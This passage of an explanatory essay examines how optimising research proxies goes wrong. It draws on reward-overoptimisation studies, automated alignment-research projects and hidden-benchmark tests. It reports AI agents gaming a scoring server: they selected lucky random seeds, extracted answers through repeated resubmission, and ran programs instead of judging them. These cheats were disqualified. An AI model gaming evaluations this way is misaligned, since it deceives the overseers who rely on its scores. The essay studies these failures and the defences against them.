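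Both studies used an AI judge as the standard of truth. The curves therefore show how far a model drifts from that judge's preferences, and any mistakes in those preferences would be additional. Neither study tested research proposals. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might stop holding once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, which they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

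### What the 97% measured

By 2026, AI agents could get around a scoring system in ways its designers had not foreseen. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic project in which nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 spent five days looking for ways to train a stronger model on unreliable labels from a weak one. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, and two human researchers recovered about 23%. The researchers had spent a week tuning four existing methods, so their result is not a limit on what people could have invented.

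The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the version that scored best by chance and built on it. Others extracted answers from the server by changing their prediction for one question, resubmitting, and using the rise or fall in the score to tell which answer was right. On a separate coding task, where a model had to judge whether programs were correct, agents ran the programs instead.

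Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempted fix. Limiting submissions helped only if the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The best method also worked on new kinds of data, recovering 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding results worse. So the agents had found something useful, but a method's original score was a poor guide to how well it would work on new kinds of data.

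In the trial on a production-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4, the method gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. This is weaker evidence against the 97% method than it seems because, according to the technical report, the trial used a different method, which had recovered 78% in the original test. Anthropic nevertheless describes the method used in the trial as the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues also suspect that their way of asking the larger model for its preferences was too crude.

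### Errors that reviewers miss

Cheating on a fixed test is often easy to recognise once someone looks for it. Bowkis and colleagues are more worried about research that people judge by reading it, because training on reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose a model writes 100 proposals. Twenty contain an obvious error, which reviewers catch 90% of the time, and another 20 contain a subtle error, which they catch 10% of the time, so reviewers reject 20 proposals. Training then cuts the obvious errors to two but leaves the subtle ones, which are rarely penalised. Reviewers now reject about four proposals, roughly 80% fewer, but the number of flawed proposals has fallen only from 40 to 22, and 20 of those 22 contain a subtle error.

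The proposals improved in this example, but training could also make them worse, because some subtle errors, such as leaving out an awkward result, make a proposal more convincing. If training doubled the subtle errors to 40, reviewers would approve about 94 of the 100 proposals, up from 80 before training, even though slightly more of the 100 would be flawed.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why reviewers might miss an AI system's mistakes. An agent might give a test file a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model under test, and human reviewers may not think to look for this error. Reviewers may also have far more work to read and less time for each piece. These arguments are plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how much approval training increases hidden errors.

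One reply is that human researchers also seek approval and make errors their colleagues miss, yet science has progressed because later work exposes many of these errors. Bowkis and colleagues accept this for most fields. Physicists, for example, eventually gave up the aether. Correction works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, as in psychology, and a field can become less reliable for a while before it improves.

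*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* argues that research on controlling very powerful AI may not get a second chance, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A reader of the paper points out that AI progress has been rapid but fairly continuous so far. If that continues, researchers might catch some mistakes with one model before they matter for the next, but this would not protect against a sudden change.

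The reply from ordinary science is stronger for projects A and B, because the field could recover from a bad choice, though it would waste money and years. But the director would still need to find out about the error, and if the result takes five years, a model could make many similarly flawed recommendations in the meantime.

### Holding back outcomes

A funder can withhold some late outcomes from the trainer and use them only to test the proxy. This leaves fewer outcomes for training, which is a serious loss when there are only 20 a year. The test should also include proposals that the trained model wrote or selected. Old records contain ordinary proposals, so a proxy could predict their outcomes well and still fail on the model's proposals.

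*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence that hidden tests help. In the study, agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. For each behaviour, the agents worked to improve scores on several benchmarks without knowing that there was another, hidden one. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases.

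The winning scores on the visible benchmarks were biased upwards because each was the highest of roughly 150. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would exceed the true value by more than 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. A fresh test of the winner removes this bias, but the bias returns if the same test is then used to choose among methods. Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a separate audit to test their choice fairly.

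A hidden test drawn from similar data may not reveal that a method is gaming the proxy. In the weak-to-strong project, methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on harder questions held back for testing. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

### Updating the proxy and limiting the search

As training changes a model's proposals, the trainer can collect new labels for them and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by

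$$\beta\,d\log k$$

Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. They derived this gain from their curve and did not test it. Each round also needs new labels, which might take days to collect if they are expert opinions but years if they are the results of five-year projects. Reviewers who provide the labels can miss the same subtle errors in every round.

A trainer can also stop early, but it is hard to know when, because the proxy's score keeps rising after the gold score peaks. A common alternative is to subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training sooner, although they warn that the finding may depend on their settings.

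A director can limit how strongly she selects on the score by choosing at random among the ten highest-scoring proposals instead of taking the top one. If the scorer is sound, as in the first example, this would reduce the expected value from 1.8 to about 1.2. If the scorer has the flaw that adds 10 points to one proposal in 100, it would raise the expected value from 0.8 to about 1.1.

### Combining proxies

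Adding a second scorer helps if its errors differ from the first's. In the bell-curve example, if the director averaged two scorers with independent errors, the top-scoring of 100 proposals would be worth about 2.0 instead of 1.8. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the second scorer would add almost nothing. Combining citations with journal tiers, for instance, would do little to correct the bias towards popularity because both tend to be higher for popular work.

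Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each kind of bad behaviour, and found that improvements from optimising only one did not carry over. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so it is hard to score well by exploiting a single benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would get 0%, while one that closed 40% on both would get 40%.

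The extra benchmarks take time to build and check. The geometric mean could also be too strict for research proposals, because an unusual project might be excellent in one respect but score zero on a criterion that turns out not to matter.

### Running rejected proposals

These tests mostly reveal proposals that the proxy overrates. To find those it underrates, a funder has to support a random sample of the proposals it would otherwise reject. The evidence for this is mostly statistical reasoning, along with small-scale cases such as the experiment by Foster and colleagues. They also ran the programs their model did not select, so they could measure what its selections missed.

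For long projects, a useful sample could take decades to collect. Suppose 5% of the rejected proposals would have been major successes. A sample of ten would miss all of them about 60% of the time, and the funder would need about 60 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it funded two a year, that would take 30 years, plus the wait for the last results. A machine learning team whose experiments take an hour could run 60 in a few days.
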